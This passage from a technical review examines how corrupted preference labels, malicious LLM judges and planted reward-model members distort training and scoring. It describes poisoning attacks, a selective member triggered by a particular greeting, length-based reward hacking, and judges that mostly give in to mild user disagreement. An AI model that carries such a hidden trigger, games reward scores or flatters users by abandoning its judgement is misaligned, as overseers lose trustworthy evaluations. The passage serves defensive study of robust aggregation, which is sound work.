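Wu then used each reward model to choose among up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. With half the labels flipped, selection did no better than picking at random, as expected, since those labels contain no information. But the reward model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more responses, so an engineer who looked only at those scores would have thought the responses were steadily improving. The correlation between score and response length also rose, from 0.16 to 0.39. If several members trained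 on the same corrupted data come to rely on length in this way, random noise in the labels will become an error they share.

Comparing several models trained on the suspect data with several trained on clean data revealed corruption even at a 10% rate. This comparison requires clean data, so a designer who buys preference data should keep a small trusted set that no supplier can alter.

Other defences change how the reward or policy is learned. *RoDiF* (2026), which concerns policies for generating actions, uses each human comparison to rule out some candidate policies. Because a single false label can rule out the correct policy, the method lets a policy disagree with up to a chosen share of the labels. With 100 comparisons and a tolerance of 10%, a policy is kept if it agrees with at least 90, so ten false labels can't eliminate the correct one. But if an important preference appears in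 only five of the comparisons, a policy can disagree with all five and still be kept.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes estimating how likely it is that someone flipped the label on each comparison, and correcting the training objective accordingly. This suits errors that follow a pattern, such as mistakes on difficult examples. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) assumes more severe corruption, in which an attacker can change a fixed fraction of the data in any way. Its algorithm for settings with several agents finds an approximate Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies where no agent would gain much by changing its own. This result requires data that covers the possible behaviours evenly, which preference data for language models rarely does.

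All three methods protect the training of one model from some bad labels, but they don't help if an adversary supplies the finished reward model.

### Corrupted judges

The closest test of an adversarial member comes from work on networks that pay strangers to run language models on their computers. In *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026), Tian, Ding and colleagues at the company DGrid AI simulated a network in which automatic judges score each output from 0 to 10 and the combined score determines the payment. They rescaled the scores from each of five judges by that judge's range over 2,000 outputs.

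One judge was bad even without an attack, and its scores correlated at −0.49 with a measure of how well the outputs matched reference answers. Although it held a fifth of the weight and stayed within the cap, it did visible harm. The mean of all five judges correlated at 0.58 with the reference measure, the trimmed mean at 0.73 and the median at 0.75, about the same as the best single judge. This fits the earlier comparison of rules, which favoured the median when the other members mostly agree.

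Tian and colleagues then made 80% of the judges malicious and measured how much the average payment changed. Each payment used three judges.

| Behaviour of the malicious judges | Change with the mean | Change with the median |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% |
| Occasional large errors | −2.2% | −0.8% |
| Scores too low | −52.1% | −57.2% |
| Scores too high | +39.3% | +44.9% |

With four malicious judges out of five, any three judges include at least two malicious ones, so they control the median. This is why the median did slightly worse than the mean in the last two rows. The trimmed mean gave the same results as the median because dropping the highest and lowest of three scores leaves the middle one. The figures measure payments, so they show how far the attackers moved the total but not how many good outputs lost to bad ones.

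An attempt to learn which judges to trust made almost no difference. The system increased a judge's weight whenever its score was within half the scale of the combined score. Honest judges typically differed by 9% to 21% of the scale, so nearly all the weights gradually rose to their maximum. Tian and colleagues suggest occasionally giving judges tasks with known answers, which would provide evidence that doesn't depend on the judges' consensus.

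Panels of language models may also share weaknesses, even when the models come from different companies. Wu tested how often models from eight providers abandoned their own choice between two responses when a user mildly disagreed. The median rate was 91% among the 13 models with a clean test. A panel of such judges would tend to give in together despite its apparent diversity.

*RoPoLL* (2026) proposes a defence for panels whose judges give each response several scores, such as one for accuracy and one for style. It uses the geometric median, which is the set of scores with the smallest total distance to all the judges' reports. Corrupted judges can't move this point arbitrarily far if they make up less than half the panel. When judges give only one score per response, the geometric median is the ordinary median. The method doesn't protect against a mistake that most of the panel makes.

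*A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) tests a different kind of cap, for security staff who must decide whether a colleague is a threat. The rule moves every report to within 0.05 of the system's own estimate before averaging. If the estimate is 0.30 and every reporter claims 1, the result is 0.35. This limits the damage even if all the reporters are hostile, which no median can do. But the rule relies entirely on the estimate. If the estimate is 0.30 when the true risk is 0.90, honest reporters can't raise the result above 0.35 either.

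### A test with a planted member

None of these experiments put a corrupted member into a reward-model ensemble and compared capped with uncapped scores, and such a test may not exist yet. Tian and colleagues came closest, but every score in their simulation was already capped. The damage bound holds mathematically for any capped mixture, so the test would measure how close the damage from a realistic bad member comes to the bound, and how much the cap reduces performance when no member is corrupted.

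A reasonable experiment would train ten reward models from different pretrained bases on trusted data. The researchers would replace zero, one, two or four of them with planted members that favour something harmless and easy to count, such as a particular greeting. One planted member would exaggerate its scores, another would reverse its ranking, and a third would be accurate except on responses with the greeting. The damage bound is 0.11 with one planted member, 0.25 with two and 0.67 with four.

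If the researchers added raw scores in the uncapped version, a difference in units could explain the result. They should rescale every member on the same reference responses in both versions, then clip scores outside the reference range only in the capped version. The capped median and capped minimum would also be useful comparisons, since the planted members might do better under the minimum than under the uncapped mean.

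Selecting the best of many responses is a good first test because it optimises a reward strongly and takes little compute to repeat. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that it came close to the highest reward possible at each distance from the starting model, while PPO, GRPO and direct preference optimisation fell well short. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on an A100, a powerful AI chip, to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Once the responses exist, testing a new planted member requires only that member's scores for them, and all the rules can be tested on the same data. Tests that train with PPO and GRPO should follow, because the division in GRPO can undo a cap.

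The main measure should be the share of correct answers on mathematics or programming tasks that a program can check. The researchers should also record how often the greeting appears, and the honest members' average loss, for comparison with the damage bound. Afrin and Shihab's experiment used 120 problems, which gave its comparisons between rules a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Using about a thousand problems would narrow that to 1 point.

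Capping would be well supported if one planted member in ten made the uncapped ensemble much worse but lowered the capped one by only a point or two, and if the cap made almost no difference with no planted members. If the uncapped ensemble did just as well as the capped one, ordinary rescaling would be enough for members of this kind, though perhaps not for an adversary who invents larger numbers. The result for the selective member, which stays within the limits on every response, is the hardest to predict. The researchers should also repeat the test with ten members that share one pretrained base. If that ensemble does worse without a planted member than the diverse ensemble does with one, a designer should spend money on independent members before working on the cap.
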